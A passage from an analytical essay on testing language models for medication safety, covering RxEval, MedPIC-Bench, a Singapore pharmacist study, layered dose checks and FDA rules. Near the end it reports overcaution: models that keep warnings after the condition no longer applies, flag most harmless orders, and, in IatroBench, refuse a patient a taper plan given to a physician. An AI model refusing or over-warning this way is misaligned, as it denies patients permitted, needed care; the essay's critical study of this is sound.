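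The knowledge scores are higher than the practice scores, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The gaps of 39 and 45 points come from subtracting the lowest practice score from each end of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score from the bottom of the knowledge range gives a gap of 15 points. The tests also used different models and different units. HealthBench's 60% is a share of rubric points, while DiagnosisArena counts correct diagnoses.

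Above all, the practice tests may be harder. Practising physicians averaged 20% on DiagnosisArena, less than half of o3-mini's score, so the model's low score on this test is little evidence that it falls short of doctors. The sorting of tests is also debatable, because the Swedish medical licensing exam is in the practice group while the Spanish and Korean ones are in the knowledge group. The review's more detailed results give 78.6% as the best MedQA score, below the range in its headline. Gong and colleagues themselves report low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks.

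Their safety figure needs the same caution. They report 40–50% accuracy on a test that covers preventing harm and recognising contraindications, but their detailed results give an average of 54.7% for the same test, and 91.2% for one specialised medical model. A simpler finding is more useful for questions about doses: only three of the knowledge tests included questions to which "insufficient information" was an acceptable answer. On the rest, a model couldn't get credit for noticing that information was missing, such as a creatinine result.

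A fairer comparison gives models different tasks on the same cases. Technology Networks describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which 21 models worked through clinical scenarios. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. On the same cases, they did consistently badly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. The study tested diagnosis, not dosing, but it shows that a model's success at the final diagnosis is a poor guide to how well it handles the earlier steps.

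### Prescribing from a hospital record

*RxEval*, published in May 2026 by Chen and colleagues, is much closer to a prescriber's work. It has 1,547 questions drawn from the records of 584 patients at a US hospital. Each question shows the model a patient's record up to the moment when a clinician prescribed something, and the model has to choose what to prescribe. Every option specifies a drug, a dose and a route, such as by mouth or into a vein. The right options are what the clinician ordered, and there are five wrong ones. Nearly half of the questions have more than one right option, and the model isn't told how many to choose.

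The most original part of the design is how it generates the wrong options. For each drug that the clinician ordered, a model from the GPT-5 series wrote out, step by step, the reasoning that led from the record to the prescription. For a patient with pneumonia, the steps might be that a shadow on a scan indicates the need for an antibiotic, a penicillin allergy rules out some antibiotics, and kidney disease affects the dose. The software then ignored or changed a step and prescribed whatever the new reasoning implied. Ignoring the allergy, for example, leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, the wrong option described earlier.

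Chen and colleagues report two main scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the model selects all of the right options and no others. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's choices that are right, with coverage, the share of the right options that it chose. (Statisticians call coverage "recall", but it has nothing to do with recalling facts.)

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

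Suppose a clinician ordered two drugs, and a model selects both plus a third. Its precision is 2/3, its coverage is 1, and its F1 is 0.8, or 80 on RxEval's scale. Its exact-match score for that question is zero. The third drug may harm the patient, so exact match deserves at least as much attention as F1.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 71.9 |
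| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 31.3 |

The best of the paper's 16 models got the whole prescription right less than half the time. The abstract's figure for the best exact match, 46.1%, is the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest F1, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on exact match. All of these models have since been superseded.

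All eight commercial models scored above 89% on MedQA, but their F1 scores on RxEval ranged from 58.9 to 77.1. A hospital that looked only at exam scores would have seen little difference between them. This spread is better evidence than the 30-point gap between GPT-4o's scores on the two tests. Those scores can't be compared directly, because F1 and exam accuracy are different measures and RxEval's questions are typically about 13 times as long.

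Extra medical training hardly helped. Chen and colleagues compared three medical models with general models built on the same foundations, and the largest gain in F1 was 2.2 points, while GPT-5 scored 12.9 points higher than GPT-4o. This supports the idea that a lack of medical knowledge no longer limits models on such tasks. It also fits the weaker claim that remains from the case for trusting knowledgeable models, that models with greater general capability make better decisions.

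However, RxEval scores depend less on patient information than the benchmark's design suggests. When the researchers removed the entire patient profile, including allergies, GPT-5 Mini's F1 fell only from 71.3 to 62.9. Removing the timeline of events in hospital had a similar effect. A model can evidently get substantial partial credit with half of the record missing. To find out whether one detail affects a model's choice, researchers have to change that detail and ask the model again, as in MedPIC-Bench.

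### Whether the recorded prescription is the right one

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two good clinicians often prescribe different drugs for the same patient. For example, either metoprolol or carvedilol can be suitable for heart failure. They say this is why they chose multiple-choice questions. If models wrote their own prescriptions, a sensible alternative would count as an error. With a fixed list, a model can lose marks for choosing an alternative only if it appears among the wrong options, and the software kept a wrong option only when something specific in the record counted against it. A physician who reviewed 95 of these options judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

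The reply is sound but incomplete. At a rate of three in 95, with five wrong options per question, about 15% of questions would contain at least one debatable option. That would matter for exact match, where a single disputed choice makes the whole answer wrong.

The physician also checked only the wrong options. For the right ones, the test relies on what the clinician ordered and on a language model's explanation of the order. That explanation can show that an order was reasonable without showing that omitting it would have been a mistake. Hospital clinicians also make errors, and a model that declined to repeat one would lose marks.

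Long prescriptions make this problem worse. GPT-5 matched the answer exactly on 69.2% of questions with one right option, but on only 6.0% of those with seven or more. Some of that drop occurs because longer prescriptions are harder to get right, but each additional order also gives two competent prescribers another chance to disagree. RxEval's overall exact-match rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would make a dangerous choice.

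Individual errors are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy, a contraindication on the drug's label. It also chose magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys clear, for a patient with a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, without inferring that the patient's kidneys were failing.

To look further into the allergy errors, Chen and colleagues took 137 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash had selected a drug on the patient's own allergy list, and reran the questions with the list repeated at the end. The model no longer chose any drug on the list in 117 cases, but still did in the other 20. Repeating the list is a strong hint about what to check, but it adds no medical knowledge, so the models must already have had the knowledge to avoid the 117 errors.

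## The view that only a checked system should be trusted

A short conventional program that compares each proposed drug with the patient's allergy list would have caught all 137 allergy errors that Chen and colleagues examined, provided the names matched. It needs no medical knowledge and makes the comparison the same way every time.

Supporters of the third view generalise from cases like this. They would have the model read the patient's long record, gather the details that bear on a drug and explain a recommendation in plain language. Other parts of the system would check the decision: a drug database, a dose calculator, fixed rules that block certain prescriptions, and a pharmacist or doctor who can refuse. People who hold this view may accept that a model beats the average doctor and still want these checks, because good average performance doesn't show which patient's dose is wrong.

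Pharmacy schools and journals express much the same view. Teaching material from the UConn School of Pharmacy allows generative AI to help with retrieval or drafting, but requires a pharmacist to evaluate the result and verify it against authoritative sources. Finch (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, applies the same division of labour to cancer drugs. An AI system may warn that a patient is likely to suffer toxic effects, but the pharmacist decides whether to change the dose, the preventive treatment or the monitoring. Pharmacists stand to benefit from this conclusion, so it needs evidence beyond their endorsement.

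This view was easy to defend when models were less accurate. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on writing drug regimens for eight intensive care patients, and seven clinicians reviewed the results. Depending on the model, between 16.3% and 57.1% of the regimens included a life-threatening recommendation. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are no longer a good argument for the view. It now depends on whether the checks catch errors that current models still make, and whether the people in the system do their jobs.

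### One prescription, layer by layer

Suppose the 82-year-old woman with a clot in her leg also takes ibuprofen for her knees, which her medication list shows. A scanned letter from another hospital mentions that she had an immune reaction to heparin two months ago. The model overlooks the letter and drafts a prescription for enoxaparin at 50 mg every 12 hours, the schedule for someone with better kidney function.

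The first check is a rule that stops the order if her weight or a recent creatinine result is missing. Both are in her record, so the order passes. Next, a drug database compares enoxaparin with her other medicines and her recorded allergies. It flags the ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. It doesn't flag the heparin reaction, because nobody copied it from the letter into the allergy field.

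The calculator then works out a creatinine clearance of 28.5 mL/min and changes the schedule to 50 mg once a day. Finally, a fixed rule compares the dose with the maximum for her weight. This rule is redundant here, but it would matter if someone had typed 500 mg.

The order now has the correct dose of a drug she shouldn't receive at all, since the label rules out enoxaparin within 100 days of such a reaction. The reaction is recorded only in the letter, but the pharmacist might read it or ask the woman whether she has ever had trouble with a blood thinner. A better model might also have found it. That is a good reason to include a model in the system, because databases and calculators handle coded fields well but free text badly.

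| Layer | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Details buried in letters and notes | Rules it knows but fails to apply |
| Completeness rule | A missing weight or an old blood test | A value that is present but wrong |
| Drug database | Interactions and recorded allergies | Anything nobody entered in a coded field |
| Dose calculator | Arithmetic errors and the wrong side of a cut-off | A wrong weight, or the wrong reason for treatment |
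| Fixed limit | A dose ten times too high | A wrong dose within the normal range |
| Pharmacist or doctor | A treatment that makes no sense for this patient | Errors she has no time or reason to look for |

The layers also depend on each other, so a mistake by the model can make the calculator's dose wrong. If the model misread the record and entered clot prevention as the reason for the woman's enoxaparin, when she needed it to treat a clot, the calculator would return too small a dose even though its arithmetic was correct. A calculator is a better check if it takes weight and creatinine directly from the nursing and laboratory records instead of from the model's summary.

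Adding a pharmacist's check can make errors much rarer because the two error rates multiply. If a model gets one prescription in ten wrong and a pharmacist misses one wrong prescription in ten, then only one prescription in a hundred is wrong and goes uncaught. This calculation assumes that the pharmacist is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any others. But the model's errors may be unusually hard to spot because they come with a fluent explanation, and she may check less carefully once she has learned that the model is usually right.

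### Six pharmacists and 91 errors

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, studied a model and a pharmacist checking the same prescriptions. They wrote 40 fictional hospital cases across 16 specialties in Singapore and planted 91 prescribing errors, adapted from errors that pharmacists had reported. The cases were complicated, with a median of 13 medication orders each. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors judged 29 of the errors capable of serious harm and another 48 capable of moderate harm.

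Six hospital pharmacists took part, four with two to five years of experience and two with more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with the model's notes attached, in random order and at least a day apart. They had 90 minutes per set and could consult their hospital's protocols. To get credit, a pharmacist or the model had to identify the problem order and what was wrong with it, and propose an acceptable remedy that posed no significant risk to the patient.

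The team first compared five models without pharmacists. Accuracy ranged from 16% for Gemini Flash to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, so they used Claude in the main experiment.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors correctly handled | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors capable of serious harm | about 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Share of flagged problems that were real | 52% | 35% | 57% |

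The 44% comes from Ong and colleagues' statement that the model raised accuracy on serious errors to 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone. Pharmacists using the model still missed about a third of the errors that could have caused serious harm.

The overall differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the three arrangements were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. With six pharmacists, only a very large difference could have reached significance. The figures weakly support the view that a checked model is better than an unchecked one.

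The model's accuracy was five points higher than the pharmacists', though chance could easily explain the difference, so the results don't support the claim that pharmacists did better. A 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that the model alone performed worse than pharmacists and should therefore assist them rather than replace them. The model's main weakness was that about two in three of the problems it raised were false alarms, which someone had to sort out.

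Pharmacists alone missed 54% of the errors, and the model alone missed 49%. If these failures were unrelated, about 26% of the errors would be missed by both, and a team that kept every correct finding would catch about 74%. The actual teams caught 61%. Either the pharmacists and the model tended to miss the same errors, or the pharmacists rejected some of the model's correct suggestions along with its false alarms. Physicians in the NOHARM experiment similarly left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4.

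The pharmacists' accuracy on errors in the dose, frequency or duration of a drug fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. This was the only category in which they scored lower with the model's help. The drop is quite possibly due to chance, because the study had so few people and used different cases in each round. If it isn't, the model's notes led some pharmacists away from answers they would otherwise have got right, since merely adding the model's correct findings to their own couldn't have lowered their score. Ong and colleagues suspect that the model's general training didn't match local dosing practice, and they compare the result with research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

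Ong and colleagues had built a version with retrieval, which looked up the hospital's drug monographs and dosing protocols. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, so the pharmacists worked with the version that had no lookup. The setup also had no dose calculator or drug database, and the researchers left out a conventional alert system because these systems differ so much between hospitals. The experiment therefore tested one model and one person, a much smaller system than defenders of this view have in mind.

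### Answers with sources attached

OpenEvidence is the best-known attempt to build one of the layers into the product. Fortune (2026) describes it as a free, ad-funded search engine for doctors that draws its answers from peer-reviewed journals and labels the strength of the evidence. In principle, a doctor can check everything by following the sources. The company says almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it.

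Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested a popular AI clinical tool's advice on medicines. The School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the errors they found included mistaken dosing recommendations for a heart medicine and a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that didn't apply. Bergsbaken recommends using such tools "in tandem with other resources".

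The miscarriage answer better shows why citing sources doesn't solve the problem. A doctor can easily catch a fabricated reference because the link leads nowhere, but has to read a real article to notice that it is about the wrong patients. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin librarians' association, praises the team for examining how the tool summarises its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

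According to the notice, the team reviewed the existing literature on OpenEvidence and ran specific queries about drug treatment. Such queries are a good way to expose faults, and the Wisconsin findings show that a doctor can get a dangerous dose from a tool that cites journals. But the findings are little help in estimating how often this happens, which would require a set of questions that represents what doctors ask.

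Two other tests, summarised in Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), do provide rates, and OpenEvidence did fairly well in both. Surbaugh and Moeller asked four AI tools how to dose long-acting antipsychotic injections, both when starting treatment and after a missed injection. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time, with one inaccurate answer, and ChatGPT 40%. One error at 95% implies about 20 questions, so ChatGPT got roughly 12 wrong. Most of the tools' mistakes concerned missed injections, where the right step depends on how late the patient is. This fits the pattern of models having more trouble when the answer depends on a patient's circumstances, although about 20 questions are too few to establish it.

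In the other test, Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered at work, with time to look things up. Three pharmacists scored the answers out of 25 for completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence averaged 17.82 and ChatGPT 15.72, but all five chatbots scored significantly lower than the original answers. This is probably the best evidence here for keeping a pharmacist involved, at least for questions that clinicians already send to a specialist.

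A third comparison, by contrast, favored general models over medical products. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, put 100 real questions from physicians to two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions covered medications as well as diagnosis, guidelines and workflow. All three general models scored higher than both medical tools on a grade combining correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

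In NOHARM, by contrast, a medical product with retrieval ranked first. The tests differ in their questions, scoring and dates, so their results don't cancel out, but together they give reason to doubt that a tool is safer just because it is built for doctors. Retrieval adds a source to the answer, but a person or system still has to decide whether that source applies to the patient. Whether sending safety questions straight to drug labels helps with that decision depends on why models make mistakes.

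### A test by the company that sells the winner

In October 2026, Doximity, a networking service for US doctors that also sells AI tools, released research in which its new dose verification tool outperformed general-use AI models. Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that the company considers the general models' dosing rife with errors.

Doximity sells the tool that performed best. Hughes calls the research the company's latest attempt to stand out as the big AI firms move into healthcare. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes clinical reliability as a major part of the company's competitive positioning and cites the launch of DoseCheck as an example. More than 190 health organisations had bought Doximity's AI suite by early November, up from 165 a quarter earlier. The company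 had also just settled a bitter legal fight with OpenEvidence that involved claims of corporate espionage, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026).

The result may still be correct, since a specialised dose checker ought to beat a general chatbot at checking doses. But a company that designs both a product and its test can easily favour the product without meaning to, for example by choosing drugs that its database covers well. A fair test would need someone with no stake in the outcome to choose the questions and decide the correct answers beforehand.

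The comparison also doesn't test how well a general model and a dose checker work together, which would be more useful to know. A hospital that adopts the third view would use both, running the model's draft through the checker. It would want to know how many of the model's wrong doses the checker stops and how many correct ones it stops as well, because a checker that rejected every dose would stop all the wrong ones.

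Doximity describes its assistant, Ask, as a composite system, in line with the layered design. The company says clinical reference work requires traceable sources, numerically exact doses and explicit handling of cases where the evidence is insufficient. These requirements are sensible, and the last is the hardest to meet with a database alone. But they are the company's account of what Ask should do, and they don't show whether it does.

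### Alerts that doctors click through

Hospitals have used automatic drug checks for decades, so we have a long record of how people respond to them. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and produce many warnings that don't matter for the particular patient. Ong and colleagues cite research in which doctors overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts.

That is the top of the range rather than a typical rate, and some overrides are correct. If 95 alerts in 100 are irrelevant, a doctor is right to dismiss those 95, but she also has to recognise the other five, and the habit of dismissing alerts makes that harder. Ong and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which such systems improved physicians' prescribing behaviour by 4.4%, with a margin of error from 2.6% to 6.2%. Fixed rules therefore help, but by much less than a list of the errors they could catch would suggest.

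One response is to make some alerts impossible to dismiss. A hard limit of 1,000 mg per dose would have stopped the paracetamol plan that GPT-4o-mini approved. But other hard limits would block treatment that a patient needs. For example, a rule that blocked enoxaparin for everyone who has ever had an immune reaction to heparin would be simple and reliable, but wrong for some patients whose reaction was long ago.

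Language models might do better than conventional alert systems because they can take more of the record into account before raising an alarm. The Nairobi trial gives this some support, since Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians followed more than three quarters of the red alerts at least in part. But red alerts were the most serious kind, and counts of conventional alerts often include far more trivial warnings.

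The opposite failure is over-reliance, in which a clinician accepts advice she would have rejected on her own. A clinic needs to know whether clinicians follow bad alerts less often than good ones, and the overall rates from Nairobi can't show that. The same overall rate could come from clinicians who follow three quarters of the good advice and none of the bad, which would be excellent, or from clinicians who follow both equally often, in which case their review doesn't separate good advice from bad.

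A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to correct advice, deliberately wrong advice or none, and count how often each group reached the wrong decision. The Singapore experiment comes close, because it randomised the order in which pharmacists worked with and without the model, and the model made many mistakes of its own. Its result on doses is consistent with over-reliance. But because nobody planted the wrong advice, the experiment can't show which suggestion changed which pharmacist's mind.

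Over-reliance may also become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a pharmacist checks 200 drafts a day. If 20 are wrong, she finds errors often and keeps looking for them. If the model makes only one error every two days, she reads hundreds of correct drafts in between, and each gives her a reason to check the next less closely. Sending her only the drafts the model is unsure about would reduce her workload, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

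A March 2026 Doximity report found that 74% of physicians use AI daily, up 10 percentage points from a year earlier, according to EMARKETER. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a separate survey in which many physicians used AI for clinical decisions while worrying about its accuracy. When a doctor asks AI a question between patients, she is the human check on the answer, whether or not she has time to open the sources.

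People also fail as checkers when no AI is involved. CLOSLER, a site on clinical excellence, describes how a two-year-old boy, De'Markus Page, died in 2024 after a hospital missed a decimal point and gave him an overdose of potassium phosphate. A fixed limit might have stopped this error, if it applied to that order and nobody could override it. In another case the site describes, staff bypassed the standard safety checks and gave an intensive care patient a drug that raises blood pressure instead of an antibiotic, and the patient died.

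Pharmacists catch a lot of ordinary mistakes. *Check Twice, Send Once* (Carleton, 2026) lists the most common reasons pharmacies call emergency departments about prescriptions: unclear directions, a wrong drug or dose, a possible allergy, and duplicates. Databases and rules can detect several of these. If software caught them first, the pharmacist would have more time for the letter about heparin.

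### Who may make the decision

US law already treats the human check as important. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends treatments to a health professional can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its clinical decision support guidance, revised in January 2026. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt.

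The legal condition concerns what the software enables the professional to do, so a tool can meet it by showing its sources and reasoning even if most users never open them. The evidence on alerts gives good reason to think that professionals often don't review recommendations on busy days, even when they can. A hospital that wants recommendations reviewed has to provide enough staff time and the kind of audits that Finch asks for.

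A company whose product doesn't qualify for the exemption can apply to the FDA for permission to market it. UpDoc (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had obtained clearance for what it calls the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform built for delivering patient care in real time. Clearance applies to a particular product and its stated uses, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general can be trusted.

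Utah has gone further and let software renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system questions patients with chronic conditions and can renew medicines a doctor has already prescribed. The pilot began with about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, so it wouldn't renew enoxaparin for either of the women with clots. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could renew drugs in that class without prior review.

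These restrictions are a form of layering that gradually removes the person. A renewal is also easier than a new prescription, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. The remaining danger is that the patient has changed since then. Her kidneys may be weaker, or she may have started another medicine, and the system has to ask about such changes or find them in a record.

A review of 250 renewals is too small to rule out a low rate of dangerous ones. Even if physicians found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the usual 95% standard (roughly three divided by the number of cases), or as many as 1,200 dangerous renewals in 100,000. A contraindication that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not come up in the first 250. To find out whether the system handles it, someone has to present the system with patients who have that condition and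 otherwise identical patients who don't.

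## Whether models apply and withdraw a contraindication as the patient changes

Testing a model on two patients who differ in a single condition shows whether it applies a rule or only repeats a warning. For example, suppose two patients have had an immune reaction to heparin, one two months ago and the other seven years ago with no antibodies left. The label rules out enoxaparin for the first patient but may allow it for the second. A model that has only learned to associate heparin reactions with avoiding enoxaparin will wrongly warn against it for the second patient too.

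Two such cases form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one case that differ in a patient detail which changes the right answer. Activation means applying a safety rule when its condition is met, and deactivation means withdrawing it when the condition isn't met. If half the questions call for a warning, a model that always warns scores 50% on single questions but never gets both versions in a pair right. Tossing a coin would give the same score on single questions and get both versions right in 25% of pairs. A model can do much better than 25% only if its answers depend on the detail that changed.

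### How MedPIC-Bench works

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes MedPIC-Bench, a test built around such pairs. Its sources include the American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria, which list drugs often unsuitable for older people, and the KIDs List, which does the same for children. The rules on pregnancy come from US labelling and an Australian government database. The team kept only rules that depend on a stated patient detail, such as age, kidney function, pregnancy or another medicine. Some of these rules are contraindications, and others call for a lower dose or a different drug.

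A language model helped draft a structured version of each rule, and people checked every field against the source. Scripts then turned the rules into questions, which experts reviewed one by one. The reviewers initially agreed 85.3% of the time on whether a question was valid, and the team dropped any they couldn't settle.

That left 467 questions. Of these, 284 describe a fixed case and ask which recommendation applies. The other 183 are counterfactual questions, in which the researchers changed a detail that decides whether the rule applies. They include 89 linked pairs, but a model sees each version separately and isn't told that the other exists. To get credit, it must select exactly the right options, and sometimes the right option is "None of the above".

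### Warnings that models fail to withdraw

The team tested 28 models, 12 of them built for medicine. Every model did worse on the counterfactual questions than on the fixed cases, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. On average, models got both versions right in 20.0% of pairs.

The 18.5-point drop does not measure the difference between recall and application, because the fixed cases also describe a patient. It may partly reflect a different mix of rules, since some, such as those that depend on the week of pregnancy, appear only in the fixed cases. This problem affects the comparison between activation and deactivation less, because most of those cases are matched. Models averaged 57.7% on activation and 37.1% on deactivation, and 25 of the 28 did worse on deactivation. In 67 pairs with one case of each kind, models were more than twice as likely to get only the activation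 case right as to get only the deactivation case right.

Models' scores varied widely with the kind of detail tested. They averaged 84.5% on counterfactual questions about pregnancy, where a familiar warning follows directly from one fact about the patient. They averaged 51.5% on kidney and dose thresholds, 39.1% on drug interactions and 30.0% on rules triggered by another illness.

One published error concerns a 73-year-old man with back pain that non-opioid painkillers haven't controlled. His creatinine clearance is 52 mL/min, and the question is which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The relevant rule lowers the dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid, only when clearance is below 30 mL/min, so the answer is "None of the above".

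Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the clearance of 52, went through the options and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then added that patients with moderate kidney impairment should take less tramadol to avoid build-up, and gave tramadol as its final answer. In the seven steps from fact to decision, the model found the right patient detail but did not keep to the rule's threshold.

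Many of the other errors look similar. Of the wrong answers to deactivation questions, 85.6% mentioned the changed detail and 69.8% kept the old selection of drugs, so at least 55% did both. Overlooking the detail can't explain those errors, although a model can mention a detail in its written reasoning without using it to reach the answer.

Medical training raised activation and deactivation scores by about 22 points each, so the gap between them barely changed. MedGemma 27B, which Google built from its general model Gemma 3 27B, scored 76.1% on activation, compared with Gemma's 53.5%, and 32.4% on deactivation, compared with 10.3%. Medical training helped much less on RxEval.

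### Whether newer models do better

| Model | Fixed cases | Counterfactual | Activation | Deactivation | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
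| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Average of 28 models | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Google's later model improved greatly on its earlier one. Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew warnings slightly more reliably than it applied them, so language models aren't inevitably worse at withdrawing warnings. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored 19 points lower than GPT-5 on withdrawing warnings.

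The percentages are consistent with a set of 68 deactivation questions. If there were 68, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 34 more right than its predecessor, which is far too many to be chance, and GPT-5.2 got 13 fewer right than GPT-5. The 13-question drop could more easily be chance, but GPT-5.2 also did worse on the fixed cases and on activation, so the decline probably isn't due to a few unusual questions about withdrawing warnings.

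The full results give the first view some support. Models that did well on the fixed cases generally did well on the counterfactual questions too, with a correlation of about 0.94 across the 28 models. This is much stronger than the correlation between MedQA and safety, though the fixed cases themselves test application. Models with the same score on the fixed cases can still differ widely on the counterfactual questions. Two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and Lingshu-32B, both scored 63.7% on the fixed cases, but HuatuoGPT-o1-70B scored 23.5% on deactivation and Lingshu-32B scored 54.4%.

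Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only 48.3% of the pairs. It answered roughly three quarters of the activation questions and three quarters of the deactivation questions correctly, so it would have solved about 58% of pairs if its correct answers had been spread randomly across them. The comparison is rough because some of the 89 pairs are of another type, but we would expect a shortfall if the model gives the same answer to both patients for some rules.

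The models that have since replaced these have no published MedPIC-Bench scores. Higher scores seem likely given the jump between the two Gemini models, but GPT-5.2's result is a good reason to test each new model rather than assume it has improved.

### Whether the test is unfair

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for choosing the right drug along with a debatable one, so a clinician might rate the models' answers higher than the absolute scores suggest. The same scoring applies to every question, however, so this is a weaker objection to the gap between activation and deactivation.

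The "None of the above" option is a bigger problem. It is often the right answer when a rule doesn't apply, but models tend to avoid it even when no safety rule is involved. Bedi and colleagues found this when they replaced the right answers to exam questions with it. This tendency probably explains some of the 20-point gap between activation and deactivation. Only tests with a different format can show whether models also warn too often without that option.

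PsiBench tests only whether a model can tell when a medication order should trigger an alert. Its 492 scenarios come from experts whose work underlies an annual check of ordering software at more than 2,000 US hospitals. Proulx, Daines and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran 40 models on it in April 2026. The models caught between 81.4% and 100% of the dangerous orders, but their specificity, the share of harmless orders they left alone, ranged from 6.1% to 81.8%. Three models caught every dangerous order but also flagged more than three quarters of the harmless ones, which made them no more useful than software that always raises an alarm.

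Software that gave an alert in every scenario would be right 63% of the time, because 311 of the scenarios require one. The least accurate of the 40 models was right 65.4% of the time.

Models also raised false alarms in *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which asks them to judge 5,001 invented prescriptions, each with a patient profile, as safe or unsafe. About half of the safe prescriptions look risky, for instance because the patient has a chronic illness that doesn't affect the drug. Llama 3.3 70B caught 88.1% of the unsafe prescriptions in the test set but also flagged 33.4% of the safe ones. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training, even though the profile often determines the right verdict. Most of these models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the best commercial ones.

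Over-warning therefore isn't just a product of the answer options in MedPIC-Bench, although the options may well exaggerate it.

A third objection is that the cases are artificial. A real record might mention the creatinine result once among hundreds of lines, which would make the task harder, but a clinician using the model could point the result out. The answer key takes each rule from one source, and another respectable source may set a different threshold or advise more caution, so a model that followed the second source would lose marks. Hou and colleagues also tested only models, so their results can't show whether a busy doctor would do better on the same pairs.

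The scores are not rates of unsafe prescribing. In *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who didn't know which system had written each medication plan rated 2 of 40 plans from a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro as unsafe. With so few plans, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, but even 17% is far below the 52% of counterfactual pairs that the model failed to solve. One likely reason is that the pairs deliberately test cases near the point where a rule starts or stops applying, and most patients are far from that point.

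### The harm of a needless warning

Someone could find these results reassuring, because a model that warns too often at least makes the safer mistake. Missing a contraindication can kill a patient, whereas a needless warning may only take up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

That is true when the pharmacist has the time and the warning is the only consequence. But when a model applies a contraindication that doesn't hold, the patient needlessly loses the drug's benefit. The man with back pain would get less relief from a lower dose of tramadol. The 62-year-old woman with a clot would get half the recommended dose if a model wrongly applied the kidney rule. Switching to another drug isn't automatically safe either, because the substitute has its own contraindications.

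Refusing to help can do similar damage. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, put sixty clinical scenarios to six leading models and scored both what they got wrong and what they left out. In one, a patient needs to come off a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. A heavily safety-trained model gave a physician a complete plan for lowering the dose step by step. It refused to give the patient the same plan, although the clinical facts were identical, and so left the patient without a safe way to stop.

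Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were also omissions, and if those count as harm, an unnecessary "avoid this drug" should too.

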